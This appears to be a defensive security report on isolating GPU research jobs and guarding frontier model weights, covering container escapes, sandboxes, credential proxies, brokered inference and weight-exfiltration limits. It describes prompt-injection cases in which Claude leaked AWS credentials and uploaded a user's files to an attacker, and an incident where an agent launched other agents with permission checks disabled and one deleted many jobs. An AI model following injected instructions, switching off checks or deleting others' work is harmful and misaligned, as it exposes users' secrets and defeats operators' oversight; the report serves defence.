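Before a container can use a GPU, a program on the host has to give it access to the driver and the device. On many clusters that program is the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which runs with root privileges. *NVIDIAScape* describes two flaws that Wiz researchers found in the toolkit a year apart. Either one let a malicious container take full control of the host.

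The security company ZeroPath attributes CVE-2024-0132, the 2024 flaw, to a race condition in which a program checks something and then uses it a moment later, when it may have changed. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.16.2 of the toolkit.

CVE-2025-23266 came from a helper program that the toolkit starts on the host to prepare each container. The helper ran as root but accepted settings from the container image, which could come from anyone. An attacker who got a cluster to start their image could run code as root on the node and read the data and models of everyone else using it. INCIBE lists the severity as 9.0 out of 10. NVIDIA received the report on 17 May 2025 and published its security bulletin 59 days later. Version 1.17.8 fixes the flaw, and operators who couldn't upgrade immediately could turn the helper off.

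Wiz presents the 2025 flaw mainly as a danger to cloud services with many customers. But as with the weaknesses at SAP, anyone who could launch a job with their own image on a developer's internal cluster could also have exploited it. A researcher who used a stranger's image from a public registry could have triggered the attack unknowingly.

The helper ran outside the container, so restricting the container's permissions would have made little difference. It handled untrusted input during setup, before the boundary was in place. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, had a comparable problem because it read a project's settings and ran commands from them before asking whether the user trusted the project.

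Wiz concludes that containers are not a strong security barrier and that operators should add at least one strong barrier, such as virtualization. This toolkit's record supports that advice.

### How the options compare

| Option | Boundary | What works on the GPU | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened container | The host's kernel, with fewer permissions | Nearly everything | Reviewed code from colleagues |
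| gVisor | A second kernel in software, though GPU calls pass through it | Most programs, on supported GPUs and drivers | Unreviewed code with ordinary GPU needs |
| Lightweight virtual machine | A separate kernel and a hypervisor | Whole GPUs | Model-written or possibly hostile code that needs a GPU |
| Partitioned GPU | Hardware limits inside one GPU | A share of one GPU | Small jobs, together with another boundary |
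| Reserved node | The machine itself | Everything | Large training runs and jobs that read frontier checkpoints |

An operator hardens a container by running the program as an ordinary user, blocking system calls it doesn't need and making most folders read-only. This slows the program only slightly, because it still calls the host's kernel directly. But some restrictions don't work with GPUs. According to Union.ai's *GPU*, the documentation for a commercial sandbox, CUDA (NVIDIA's system for running programs on GPUs) won't start in one of the sandbox's modes, even though the program can detect the GPU.

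Adding a GPU to NVIDIA's OpenShell sandbox lets the code inside reach the GPU driver. NVIDIA advertises that the security policy stays unchanged, and that may well be true of the rules on files and system calls.

gVisor puts its own program, the Sentry, between the job and the host. The Sentry handles the job's system calls itself and may make only a limited set of calls to the real kernel, so many kernel flaws are out of the job's reach. But it can't do the GPU driver's work. It copies each GPU request and passes it to NVIDIA's driver on the host, provided the request is of a type on its list.

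gVisor blocks access to flaws in driver features outside that list, but its developers acknowledge that the sandbox is "much less effective" against flaws in the features it passes through. It also doesn't check the memory areas that the GPU uses for direct transfers. Operators therefore have to keep the driver up to date. However, each version of gVisor works only with particular driver versions, because NVIDIA may change the format of driver requests in any release. An operator who needs an urgent driver fix may have to wait for gVisor to support it.

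gVisor runs PyTorch and most CUDA programs without changes. However, it doesn't support the device files that control partitioned GPUs, and its GPU support may not work on Kubernetes clusters outside Google's managed service.

A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor isolates it from the host. Kata Containers, an open-source project, starts a small virtual machine for each pod, so researchers can keep their usual container images. With GPU passthrough, the virtual machine controls a whole physical GPU, and NVIDIA's driver runs inside it. Code that exploits a driver flaw takes over the virtual machine's kernel instead of the host's. It would need a second flaw, in the hypervisor or the hardware, to reach other jobs.

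The software that prepares the GPU for the container also runs inside the virtual machine, so a flaw like CVE-2025-23266 would probably give an attacker root access to the virtual machine but not to the node. gVisor might not have contained that flaw on clusters where NVIDIA's toolkit sets up gVisor's containers, because the software that prepares the GPU ran on the host.

Passthrough is less flexible than an ordinary container. Kata attaches the GPU when the virtual machine starts, and no other job can use that GPU until the virtual machine stops. The operator then has to reset the GPU and clear its memory for the next job. Start-up is also slower. Kata recommends raising Kubernetes' two-minute limit for starting a container, since downloading a large image into the virtual machine can take longer than that. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation*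 (2025) reports that Kata's virtual machines also use more resources than ordinary containers.

NVIDIA's *GPU Operator with Kata Containers* explains how administrators can label some nodes for virtual machines and keep running ordinary containers on the rest of the same cluster.

Isolation also hides activity from security software on the host. Anthropic's Cowork runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer, and corporate customers complained that their security tools couldn't monitor activity inside it. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

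NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature divides one GPU among several jobs in hardware, giving each partition its own memory and computing units. This keeps jobs out of each other's GPU memory, but their containers share the host's kernel and driver, so code that escapes its container can still take over the node. Only high-end data-center GPUs have MIG (VG and PS, *GPU-Virt-Bench*, 2025). Software can divide other GPUs, but software limits are better suited to sharing capacity fairly among colleagues than to stopping hostile code.

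The simplest option is to reserve each node for one person's jobs. An escape then exposes the node's own account and that person's other jobs, but not anyone else's jobs. Every GPU feature works at full speed, including the fast network between nodes, though that network still needs its own isolation. However, a job that uses one GPU on an eight-GPU node leaves seven idle, which at $2 an hour each wastes $14 an hour.

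A developer could reserve separate nodes for only the jobs that read frontier checkpoints, which in the earlier example were nine a day. Even if each of these jobs used a single GPU for four hours, the idle GPUs on their nodes would cost about $500 a day. Code that escaped from any of the other 2,151 jobs would then be on a node with no frontier job.

### What isolation costs in speed

Published measurements of GPU passthrough differ, mainly because they cover different workloads. In *MaLV-OS* (2025), Bitchebe and Balmau trained three models on a server and then in a virtual machine with the same number of processors and amount of memory. OpenNebula, a cloud management software company, tested inference on a GB200, a much newer NVIDIA chip. Hivenet, which rents out computing power, measured how fast GPUs in one machine could exchange data. For confidential computing, which encrypts a virtual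 machine's memory so that the host can't read it, *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) compared two virtual machines rented on Microsoft's cloud.

| Test | Conditions | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitchebe and Balmau | Training on one to eight V100 GPUs | The same server without a virtual machine | 13 percent slower on average, 37 percent at worst |
| OpenNebula | Inference on one GPU, with 512 tokens in and 256 out | Bare metal | Throughput within 4 percent, latency within 3 percent |
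| Hivenet | Eight RTX 5090 GPUs exchanging 1 GB messages | Bare metal | 19.34 GB/s, against 19.25 on bare metal |
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | Llama 2 7B on one H100 | An ordinary virtual machine | Less than 10 percent overhead |

The 37 percent figure is for a model that segments medical images, running on eight GPUs. Bitchebe and Balmau attribute it to image preparation, which runs on the CPU, where virtualization adds more overhead. The virtual machine also read its data through a shared folder, which may have slowed it further. Training a language model on preprocessed text puts much less load on the CPU, so it would probably slow down less. But a 13 percent slowdown would stretch a 21-day run to nearly 24 days, so a developer should measure its own workload before moving a large run.

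None of these four tests covers training across several nodes. Such training also needs fast network cards inside its virtual machines, which the operator has to test separately.

The confidential computing result may not carry over to training either, because training moves more data between the CPU and the GPU. NVIDIA reports "minimal" overhead in its own tests on newer GPUs, but those also measured inference. Unlike a sandbox, confidential computing protects the job from the host, which could help keep frontier weights from an intruder who already controls the node.

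gVisor's developers call its GPU overhead negligible but give no figures. That is plausible for a program that spends nearly all its time computing on the GPU, since the extra cost arises when the program makes system calls. gVisor's *Performance Guide* reports no added cost for ordinary memory access. A job that opens millions of small files would suffer more. gVisor (2021) published results from Ant, a Chinese financial technology company, where 70 percent of applications had less than 1 percent overhead and another 25 percent had less than 3 percent. Ant's engineers had worked on reducing the overhead, and their figures don't cover GPU jobs specifically.

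### Running the code away from the model

When a developer trains a model to write software, the model runs on GPUs, but the programs it writes usually need only a CPU, so the developer can run them on separate machines. The model writes a program, a controller sends it to a new sandbox, the sandbox runs the tests, and the controller passes the results back to the training job. The sandbox holds no weights or storage credentials, and it has no GPU driver to attack.

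*Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026) reports that Tencent, the Chinese internet company, runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day for reinforcement learning. Its engineers chose gVisor over small virtual machines partly because gVisor starts faster and can run inside the ordinary virtual machines they already had.

The main risk the engineers investigated was wrong test results. gVisor reimplements Linux's system calls, so a correct program may fail if one of them behaves slightly differently. They ran 74,379 test cases both in gVisor and in ordinary containers. At first, 85.18 percent passed in gVisor, compared with 86.78 percent in containers. After fixes, 86.91 percent passed in gVisor.

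A sandbox can't make a program more correct, so its small lead must come from unreliable tests or changes in the test setup. On one set of 89 tasks, two still failed only under gVisor. Tencent traced about 1.7 percent of all cases to compatibility problems. At that rate, a million runs would include about 17,000 wrong results. Because the test result is the reward in reinforcement learning, many of these would penalize the model for writing working code.

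Anthropic made a similar split for its hosted agents. Its *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) explains that the company first put everything in one container, including the program that calls the model, the code the model wrote and the credentials, so an attacker could get the credentials by persuading Claude to read its own environment. Anthropic then moved the program that calls the model out of the container and started a sandbox only when the agent needed one. This also cut the median wait for the first word of a response by roughly 60 percent.

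The split suits reinforcement learning on programming tasks, most tests of AI agents, and data processing that doesn't use a GPU. It doesn't work for code that has to run alongside the model, such as a new training algorithm or a program that examines the model's internal calculations. An agent that writes faster GPU routines needs a GPU to test them, but not a valuable model, so it can test them in a GPU sandbox with random numbers in place of weights. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* lists Modal, a cloud company, as one supplier of sandboxes with GPUs.

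Results from the sandbox are also untrusted. If the controller loads them as a pickle file, any code in that file runs on the controller, outside the sandbox. The controller should accept only plain data in a fixed format, with a size limit.

### Credentials inside a sandbox

No sandbox limits what code can do with a credential available inside it. If a job holds a token that grants access to every frontier checkpoint, its code can read all of them without escaping the sandbox. In the earlier formula, a perfect sandbox would remove N(n) and the other jobs' permissions but leave the job's own A(j).

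Anthropic tested a similar case in an internal exercise in February 2026. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked routine but included a step telling Claude to read the employee's AWS credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic's model-level defenses depend on what the user appears to want, and here the user had supplied the instructions. The company concluded that only limits on the environment would have prevented the leak, by keeping the credentials out of reach or blocking the outgoing request.

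A developer can keep credentials out of the sandbox by putting a proxy between the sandbox and the services it uses. The code sends requests without credentials, and the proxy adds a credential to any request that matches a rule before forwarding it. Anthropic uses this design for the version of Claude that works in Slack channels. If no rule matches, its proxy forwards the request without a credential when the destination is on an allowed list, and blocks it otherwise. Administrators can limit a credential to one host, to addresses that begin with a certain path, or to read-only requests.

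A proxy can also check what a request would do. InfoQ (2025) describes how the web version of Claude Code handles Git, which programmers use to store and share code. The sandbox has only a limited credential for Anthropic's proxy. The proxy checks, for example, that the agent is sending its changes to the branch it may edit.

Anthropic considered narrower credentials for its hosted agents but decided they weren't enough by themselves. Narrowing a token means guessing what a model can't do with it, and that guess becomes less reliable as models improve. A token that never enters the sandbox can't appear in a log there or on another agent's message board, and nobody can use it after the sandbox closes.

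The code can still send any request the rules allow, including one for a frontier checkpoint. The rules therefore have to allow access only to the job's declared inputs, and the developer still needs network limits.

Proxies also suit small requests better than large ones. Sending a 2 TB checkpoint through a single proxy at 10 Gbit/s would take about 27 minutes. If 500 nodes each read their own 4 GB share directly at 10 Gbit/s, they would finish in about three seconds. A large run may therefore need narrow credentials for its checkpoints and a proxy for everything else, such as the experiment tracker and the code repository.

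### What the proxy has to withstand

A credential proxy handles requests from code that may be hostile and can use credentials the code doesn't have, so it is a likely confused deputy, as OpenAI's package service was. It has to identify which sandbox sent each request, so that one job can't use another's rules. It must also interpret an address exactly as the destination will. If a service redirects a request elsewhere, the proxy shouldn't forward the credential, and it has to remove any credential that a service repeats in its reply. The proxy has to decrypt encrypted traffic to do this, which gives it access to all the data that passes through.

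One of Anthropic's own proxies failed because it checked only where requests were going. Cowork had to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so its proxy allowed all requests to that address. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because it went to an approved address.

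Anthropic now treats each allowed address as permission to use every function available there. It fixed the problem with a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token, so an attacker's key no longer works. The proxy runs inside Cowork's virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other. On a research cluster, code might gain root access inside its virtual machine, so running the proxy outside that machine and having it identify each sandbox by its network connection would be safer.

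Anthropic found that the established components it used, such as gVisor and the hypervisors, held up, but its own proxy failed. It concluded that "the weakest layer is the one you built yourself". A developer that builds a credential proxy should expect to spend more effort reviewing the proxy than the sandbox around the code. The developer can also limit the damage from a mistake by keeping the credentials in a separate store that gives each proxy only the ones it needs, and by giving frontier jobs a proxy that no other jobs can reach.

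## Which research can be done without loading the raw weights?

A job with permission to read a frontier checkpoint can also copy it, however narrow its other permissions are. But much research on frontier models needs only the model's answers or some of its internal calculations. Brokered inference can provide these without letting research jobs read the weight files. A small, closely guarded service holds the weights, and the jobs send it requests and receive outputs.

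A research job's permissions, A(j), then let it query the model but not read its checkpoint. Only the service's own job identity can read the checkpoint, and research code doesn't run under that identity or on the service's nodes.

### One evaluation from start to finish

Testing a frontier model on 5,000 questions, with answers of about 2,000 tokens each, produces about ten million tokens. (Tokens here are the word fragments that language models read and write, not access tokens.)

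The researcher's job configuration names a model instead of a checkpoint folder, and the scheduler can start the job on a node without GPUs. The job authenticates with an access token that only the inference service accepts. The service checks the token, identifies the researcher and looks up whether she may query this model. The developer can let more people query a model than read its files. In the earlier example, it could let the 585 researchers who aren't approved to read frontier checkpoints query the models.

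The service then checks her quota, which should cover all her jobs together. If she is within it, the service passes the questions to GPU servers that loaded the weights when they started. It sends back the answers, and her own code grades them. If the answers are programs, her job runs them in a separate sandbox.

For each request, the service records the job, the researcher, the model, the type of output and the amount of text. Keeping the full questions and answers would help an investigator more, but the records would then need the same protection as other sensitive logs.

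A malicious package in this job could read the model's answers and use up the researcher's quota on its own questions. It couldn't copy the checkpoint, because the job has no credential that opens it. To get the weights, the attacker would have to find a flaw in the service, which has them in memory and processes text from every caller.

### Fewer copies and narrower interfaces

The US research organization RAND (2024) interviewed about 30 security and AI experts for its report on protecting model weights. The report recommends that developers keep the weights in a few centrally managed places, where researchers can't make extra copies for themselves. Several people, including a senior executive, would have to approve a full copy, and at most 20 people would be able to make one.

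RAND also recommends that nobody read the weights directly. Even people with permission to work with them would use an interface that makes copying difficult, and RAND offers three versions of it. These recommendations are part of the security level that RAND designed to withstand insiders and criminal groups.

| Interface | What researchers can run | What limits copying |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed service | Only the functions that the service offers | The security team's review of each function |
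| Capped environment | Any code | A limit on total output, such as 1 percent of the weights' size per year |
| Isolated network | Any code, with unlimited output inside the room | No outside connections, and checks on devices that people carry in or out |

Brokered inference is a reviewed service, and its reviewers have to consider what someone could do by calling a function many times. RAND gives the example of a function that returns a single weight, which someone could call repeatedly until they had the whole model.

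RAND says most uses of a model don't require flexible access to its full weights. But it notes that popular software for debugging and interpretability (the study of how a model computes its answers) fits none of the three versions, because the software gives the user all the weights. A developer that follows RAND's advice therefore has to replace some research tools as well as change permissions.

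The experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought the weights couldn't be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. RAND argues that better interfaces would ease this conflict. That is plausible, since a researcher who can get her results from a service has less reason to ask for the files.

### What each kind of research needs

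| Research | What the job sends | What it gets back | Does it need the files? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling and most evaluations | Questions | Text, sometimes with a few scores | No |
| Fine-tuning | Training examples and a measure of error | Progress figures and a trained version to query | Usually not |
| Interpretability | Questions, with instructions to read or change internal values | Selected values or a summary | Often not |
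| Architecture and low-level code | Not suited to a service | Not suited to a service | Yes, for work on an existing frontier model |

A few evaluations need more than the text a model generates. Multiple-choice tests often compare the scores a model gives each possible answer, so the service has to return those scores, though not the scores for every other word. Research on new ways of choosing the next token may need a long list of scores at every step. A test that follows a model's progress through 200 checkpoints is also possible, but the service has to load them one after another, and loading them could take longer than running the test.

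### Fine-tuning through a training interface

Tinker lets researchers fine-tune a model without managing it themselves. It was Thinking Machines Lab's first product, according to *Fine-Tuning Simplified*. Customers use it to fine-tune models whose developers have published the weights.

A Thinking Machines customer writes a Python script that contains the data, the training loop and the loss function, which measures the model's error. The script runs on the customer's own CPU, and Thinking Machines runs the training on its GPUs.

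The script controls the training through four main functions:

- `forward_backward` runs the model on a batch of examples and calculates how each trainable weight should change to reduce the error.
- `optim_step` makes those changes.
- `sample` generates text from the current version of the model.
- `save_state` saves the training so that it can resume later.

These functions are enough for reinforcement learning as well as ordinary fine-tuning. The script can sample answers, score them on the researcher's machine and send the scored answers back for training. According to the documentation for retrain, a separate training tool that can use Tinker, the dataset loads locally and the service stores the checkpoints.

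According to Thinking Machines' current documentation, *TrainingClient*, customers typically start by creating a LoRA training client, which trains a small adapter and leaves the original weights unchanged. A researcher testing a method that changes every weight would need a different service. An earlier version of the documentation listed full fine-tuning as a future feature.

With Tinker, researchers can control the details of training without handling the weights. Tinker isn't evidence that such an interface keeps weights secret, because it isn't meant to. Thinking Machines lets customers download their trained weights and use them elsewhere, and Baseten, which offers similar functions, also lets customers download checkpoints. Downloads do little harm when the original model is public. A developer that built such a service for a frontier model would have to remove the download function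 and let researchers test their adapters through the service instead.

An internal service would also have to restrict loss functions. RAND warns that an engineer could easily extract the weights through code that runs the model with any loss function and returns the result. Tinker lets customers select built-in loss functions by name, and Thinking Machines says these cover most uses. An internal service could accept only the names of built-in functions and have the security team review any new function before adding it.

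RAND suggests a different interface, with two functions that only trusted researchers could use. The first accepts the numbers that represent the input text and returns the output of the model's final layer. The researcher's code then calculates the error and how that output should change to reduce it. She sends those changes to the second function, which works backward through the model and returns the corresponding changes for the input. She can use any loss function she likes because it runs outside the service. However, the service has to return far more data for each token than if it returned only text.

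### Experiments on a model's internals

Interpretability researchers record a model's activations, the values each layer calculates and passes on. They may also change some of these values to see how the model's answer changes. Most tools for this are designed for a model loaded in the researcher's own program.

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to run experiments remotely instead of loading the raw weights. NNsight is an open-source Python library for writing the experiments. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which the US National Science Foundation supports, is a shared service that runs them on large open-weight models.

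The researcher writes ordinary PyTorch code that specifies which activations to read or change and which results to keep. NNsight turns this code into a graph, a list of operations and the connections between them, and sends it to NDIF instead of running the code immediately. The servers that hold the model carry out the operations while the model processes the researcher's text, and NDIF returns the results the researcher chose to keep. Researchers can also calculate gradients, change how the model's attention works and run small training loops.

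By 2021, Anthropic had built Garçon, an internal tool for remote experiments. As Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe it, Garçon lets researchers insert arbitrary code into a running model, so it is unsafe for several people to share an instance and each researcher needs their own. NDIF can serve many people from one instance because it accepts a graph of operations instead of arbitrary code. A security team could inspect the graph before it runs, though NNsight supports 217 basic PyTorch operations, which is a lot to review for possible misuse.

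Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed the same experiment on NDIF and on a researcher's own cluster node, using models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. The experiment was activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. On the cluster node, loading time grew almost in proportion to the model's size, while NDIF already had the models loaded. Sending the experiment to NDIF added roughly the same delay for every model, and remote runs were faster from 3 billion parameters upward. Frontier models are much larger, so the delay should matter even less for them.

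In a comparison with Petals, a system in which volunteers' machines each run part of a model, NDIF performed about equally well on ordinary inference. NDIF was much faster at activation patching because it made the changes and calculated the result on the server, whereas Petals had to send activations to the researcher's machine and back.

A shared service might let more researchers study large models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that about 61 percent of those published since February 2023 still used models scoring under 40 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They suspect that engineering difficulties were partly responsible, because more capable open-weight models were available.

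A narrower tool can be faster. *vLLM-Lens* describes an add-on that lets researchers request activations, or changes to them, in an ordinary inference call to vLLM, a program for serving language models. In its developers' test, generating 1,000 answers from a 30-billion-parameter model while collecting one layer's activations took about 20 percent longer than running vLLM alone. The add-on was 10.6 times as fast as the version of NNsight that used vLLM at the time. In a provisional test, a newer version of NNsight was equally fast on one GPU but 1.9 times slower on four. The developers had tuned their tool on the same cluster they used for the comparison, and they didn't test NNsight's remote service.

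They also tested three lie-detection probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, on a trillion-parameter model. The test of 371 samples took under four and a half minutes on four nodes. So remote or shared inference software can already handle some interpretability work on very large models at a practical speed.

*vLLM-Lens* covers only the residual stream, the main set of values that passes from one layer to the next. This rules out many experiments, but a security team would have much less to review. A developer could offer a tool like this to most researchers and reserve a more flexible one for the few whose experiments need it.

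Neither tool was built to keep weights secret. NDIF gives each experiment a copy of the model's parameters instead of direct access to the shared ones, which prevents one user from changing the model for everyone else. To host a secret model, NDIF would also have to stop experiments from returning the copied parameters. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say companies could technically support their system while keeping weights secret, but don't demonstrate this.

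NDIF also uses Ray to pass requests to its servers. Since Ray is designed to run any code it receives, a developer that adopted NDIF's software would have to make sure that research jobs could reach only the public front end and not the Ray cluster behind it.

### Work that still needs the weights

Some work can't be done through an interface. An engineer testing a new way to compress a model can measure speed with random weights, but needs the real ones to see whether the answers get worse. Someone repairing a damaged checkpoint has to open the file. A researcher with a new architecture can usually start by training a small model from scratch, but converting an existing frontier model to that architecture requires the existing model's weights.

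RAND's other two interfaces are meant for this kind of flexible work. For the capped environment, RAND gives an example limit of 400 KB an hour, or about 3.5 GB a year. That is about nine times as fast as a person can read, which RAND estimates is at most about 100 bits a second. Researchers could get error messages, test results and simple charts out of the environment, but they would have to analyze large logs inside it.

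As an alternative, RAND suggests limiting each approved researcher to 1 GB of output a month and fixing the number of accounts, for example at 50. It advises developers to assume that a thief needs no more than a tenth of the model's size in memory, since a compressed or partial copy may be good enough. For the 2 TB model in the earlier example, that is 200 GB, which one account could send out in almost 17 years and all 50 together in four months.

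The personal quotas also add up to much more than RAND's suggested limit for the environment. That limit is one percent of 2 TB, or 20 GB, a year, but 50 researchers could use 50 GB in the first month. So the developer needs a limit on the total here too.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed strongly about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and only a minor inconvenience, while others thought they wouldn't work and would severely disrupt legitimate research. Who is right probably depends largely on whether researchers have good enough tools to finish their analysis inside the environment.

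The isolated network allows the most flexible work, but RAND says it costs more and is harder to scale. It would admit at most 50 people, compared with 100 for the capped environment. These limits may be enough if other researchers can use a service. In the earlier example, nine jobs a day needed a frontier checkpoint. If six of them only sampled text or trained adapters, the service could run those, leaving three for the stricter environments.

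### How much could leave through the service

An intruder who took over the service could try to send the weights out in its replies. The amount of data it returns sets a limit on how fast this could happen. If a model has S bytes, and the service returns b bytes for each of n tokens a day, then sending the whole model takes at least

t = S / (nb) days.

With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, identifying one token takes 17 bits, so the researcher's ten million tokens contain about 21 MB. The following table shows how long sending 2 TB would take at ten million tokens a day, for a model whose layers each produce 8,192 two-byte values per token.

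| What the service returns for each token | Data per day | Time to send 2 TB |
|---|---|---|
| The token itself | 21 MB | 258 years |
| One two-byte score from a probe | 20 MB | 274 years |
| One layer's activations | 164 GB | 12 days |
| Scores for all 131,072 possible tokens | 2.6 TB | 18 hours |

An intruder could send the four-bit version of the model through one layer's activations in about three days.

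The service can avoid returning activations by running the probe itself and sending back only the score. The simplest probes are lists of numbers, so the service can accept one from a researcher without running her code where it could reach the weights. But if she later wants to test a new idea on the same activations, she has to run the model again.

The 258-year estimate is also based on a limit of ten million tokens for the entire service. If each of the 600 researchers could receive that many, the service would return almost 13 GB a day, enough to send the 2 TB in 157 days or the four-bit version in 39.

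In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) write that services for paying customers often return hundreds of gigabytes a day. At 1,000 GB a day, an intruder could send out a 1 TB model in about one day. They propose having a separate, trusted server check whether the model would really have produced each reply. In their tests on open-weight models of up to 30 billion parameters, this cut the usable capacity enough that the same theft would take more than 200 days. The method checks generated text, so a service that also returned activations would need another safeguard for them.

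*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) develops a way to check continuously for weight leaks while keeping false alarms rare. It concludes that verification can limit leaks through a service's responses but not eliminate them, because the service has to answer its users. Even a very slow leak could carry a password, so the servers that hold the weights should store as few other secrets as possible.

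The volume of output only sets an upper limit on how much of the weights can leave. Normal replies contain much less information about the exact weights than their size would allow. But someone may be able to reproduce part of a model, or much of its behavior, without copying the files.

### Learning about a model from its outputs

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the final layer of some commercial models by querying them as a customer could. The attack uses the scores a model gives to possible next tokens. No commercial service they knew of returned all of these scores, but they could reconstruct them from the more limited features some services offered. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response to make the attack harder.

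In the example above, the final layer would have about 1.1 billion weights, or only 0.1 percent of a trillion-parameter model. The attack should still concern anyone designing an internal service, because researchers often want the complete scores that commercial providers withhold, and RAND's reviewed interface for inference would allow them. A developer would be safer returning only the scores that an experiment needs.

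Distillation trains a second model on the first one's answers until it behaves similarly, without recovering any of the first model's weights. RAND lists distillation among the ways to steal a model, and its references include Orca, a 2023 model that learned from explanations written by GPT-4. The second model is usually weaker than the original, but it may be good at the tasks its training covered.

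Limits designed to stop someone copying the weights do little against distillation. Suppose imitating one skill takes a billion tokens of answers, which is only 2.1 GB of data. One researcher with a quota of ten million tokens a day could collect that in 100 days, and ten researchers could collect it in 10 days.

RAND recommends watching for unusual numbers of queries and blocking apparent distillation attempts. It suggests adding up each user's activity across sessions, and all users' activity over the same period, so that people can't hide an attempt by splitting it across sessions or users. Detecting and blocking distillation is harder inside a developer than on a public service, because researchers have good reasons to collect a large model's answers, including to train smaller models.

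A developer could instead give large quotas only to projects approved to generate training data, and store their results where other jobs can't read them. It would also need to control where those results can go, because even under the earlier egress limit of 1 Mbit/s, a billion tokens could leave the research environment in less than five hours.

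## What do AI developers say they do, and what does it cost their research?

AI developers have published a fair amount about how their employees get access to model weights, but very little about what their training jobs can read. Some statements describe current practices, while others are dated plans or general aims. Developers have published even less about how much these measures hinder their research.

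### OpenAI's account from 2024

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes the company's research clusters as they were two years before agents broke out of them. The clusters ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud and used Kubernetes.

Employees asked for access through a service called AccessManager, which sent each request to the people responsible for that resource. More than one person had to approve access to storage that held model weights. Access to sensitive resources expired after a set period unless the employee renewed it.

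OpenAI also used Kubernetes' permission rules to restrict what its jobs could do, and automatic checks to restrict their containers' privileges and network access. Jobs could connect only to approved internet addresses. For "some higher-risk tasks", OpenAI added the gVisor sandbox, though it didn't specify which tasks. Only authorized users and workloads could retrieve stored passwords and keys.

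OpenAI presented these as its current practices in June 2024. But it introduced its list of protections for weights with the words "may include", and it allowed exceptions if other controls compensated for them.

The account covers who could get access to the weights but not what access each job inherited. A developer can have permission rules for jobs whether each job has its own identity or a whole department shares one. When a researcher's grant expires, she keeps the same effective access if she can still launch jobs under an identity that reads the same storage. By 2026, many of OpenAI's research runs shared a credential for the package service, so the company's commitment to least privilege had not ruled out sharing.

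### Anthropic's controls on weights

Anthropic was still implementing two-party control in July 2023, according to its *Frontier Model Security*. By May 2025, the company reported that the control was in force as part of its ASL-3 measures. An employee who needs access to weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. Access ends automatically after a limited period.

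Two-party control is also a rule about employees. Anthropic's report doesn't specify whether a researcher needs the same approval to launch a job that loads the weights. If she doesn't, her code can read the weight files without that approval, even though she would need it to access them from her own account.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed ten controls on model weights. One requires privileged cloud identities to reauthenticate every hour, but Anthropic doesn't specify whether these include job identities, which can usually renew their credentials without anyone logging in.

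Another control rejects requests to use sensitive resources if they come from outside approved network locations, so a leaked storage token would be useless outside those locations. A third prevents anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside Anthropic's security perimeter. A job might still be able to copy a checkpoint to a less restricted folder inside the perimeter.

Anthropic published a second risk report in August 2026. According to a security blog's detailed account, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), the report again lists ten controls but redacts the caveats on six, without identifying which six. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether, for example, two-party control has exceptions for automated accounts. Sophisticated insiders and state attackers with novel methods remain outside the scope of the ASL-3 protections. Anthropic added that no frontier developer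 currently meets the higher standard of protecting against them.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) comes closer to addressing job identities. It reports that a company-wide effort, begun in early April, reduced the number of "human and automated accounts" with standing access to systems containing weights or customer data. The automated accounts may well include job identities. Anthropic gives no numbers from before or after the reduction, so outsiders can't judge its size.

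As part of the same effort, Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default and required internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating. At SAP, missing authentication between internal services had let one customer's job take over a cluster. Anthropic also retired some shared internal services but doesn't name them.

### What internal agents may do

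Developers' statements about AI agents are more specific, partly because agents have already caused incidents. In February 2026, Anthropic ran some but not all of its autonomous coding agents in sandboxes. Employees occasionally ran small prototypes from their own development environments without further supervision, usually with restricted permissions.

The August risk report describes an incident in which one employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. According to ai.rud.is, old instructions caused the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic's monitoring did not cover these agents, and staff discovered them only because of the deletion. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. *Anthropic Risk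 Report* (thezvi, 2026), another outside reading, lists the case as one of "unmonitored unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources".

If Anthropic's explanation is right, the agent's permissions covered jobs that weren't its own. With narrower permissions, the mistake would only have produced an error message, whether or not anyone was monitoring. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the permission checks. Its monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters.

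On 31 August, Anthropic said it uses sandboxes or automatic classifiers for its most autonomous internal agents. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection. For cyber evaluations, it asks outside partners to keep the keys for its models outside the test environment, and says it does the same internally.

None of this amounts to a list of what an agent can reach. A US congressman asked Anthropic for something close to one when he asked which internal systems a compromised model could reach. In a follow-up letter, he said this was among the questions Anthropic had not fully answered (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026).

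### Practices, plans and aims

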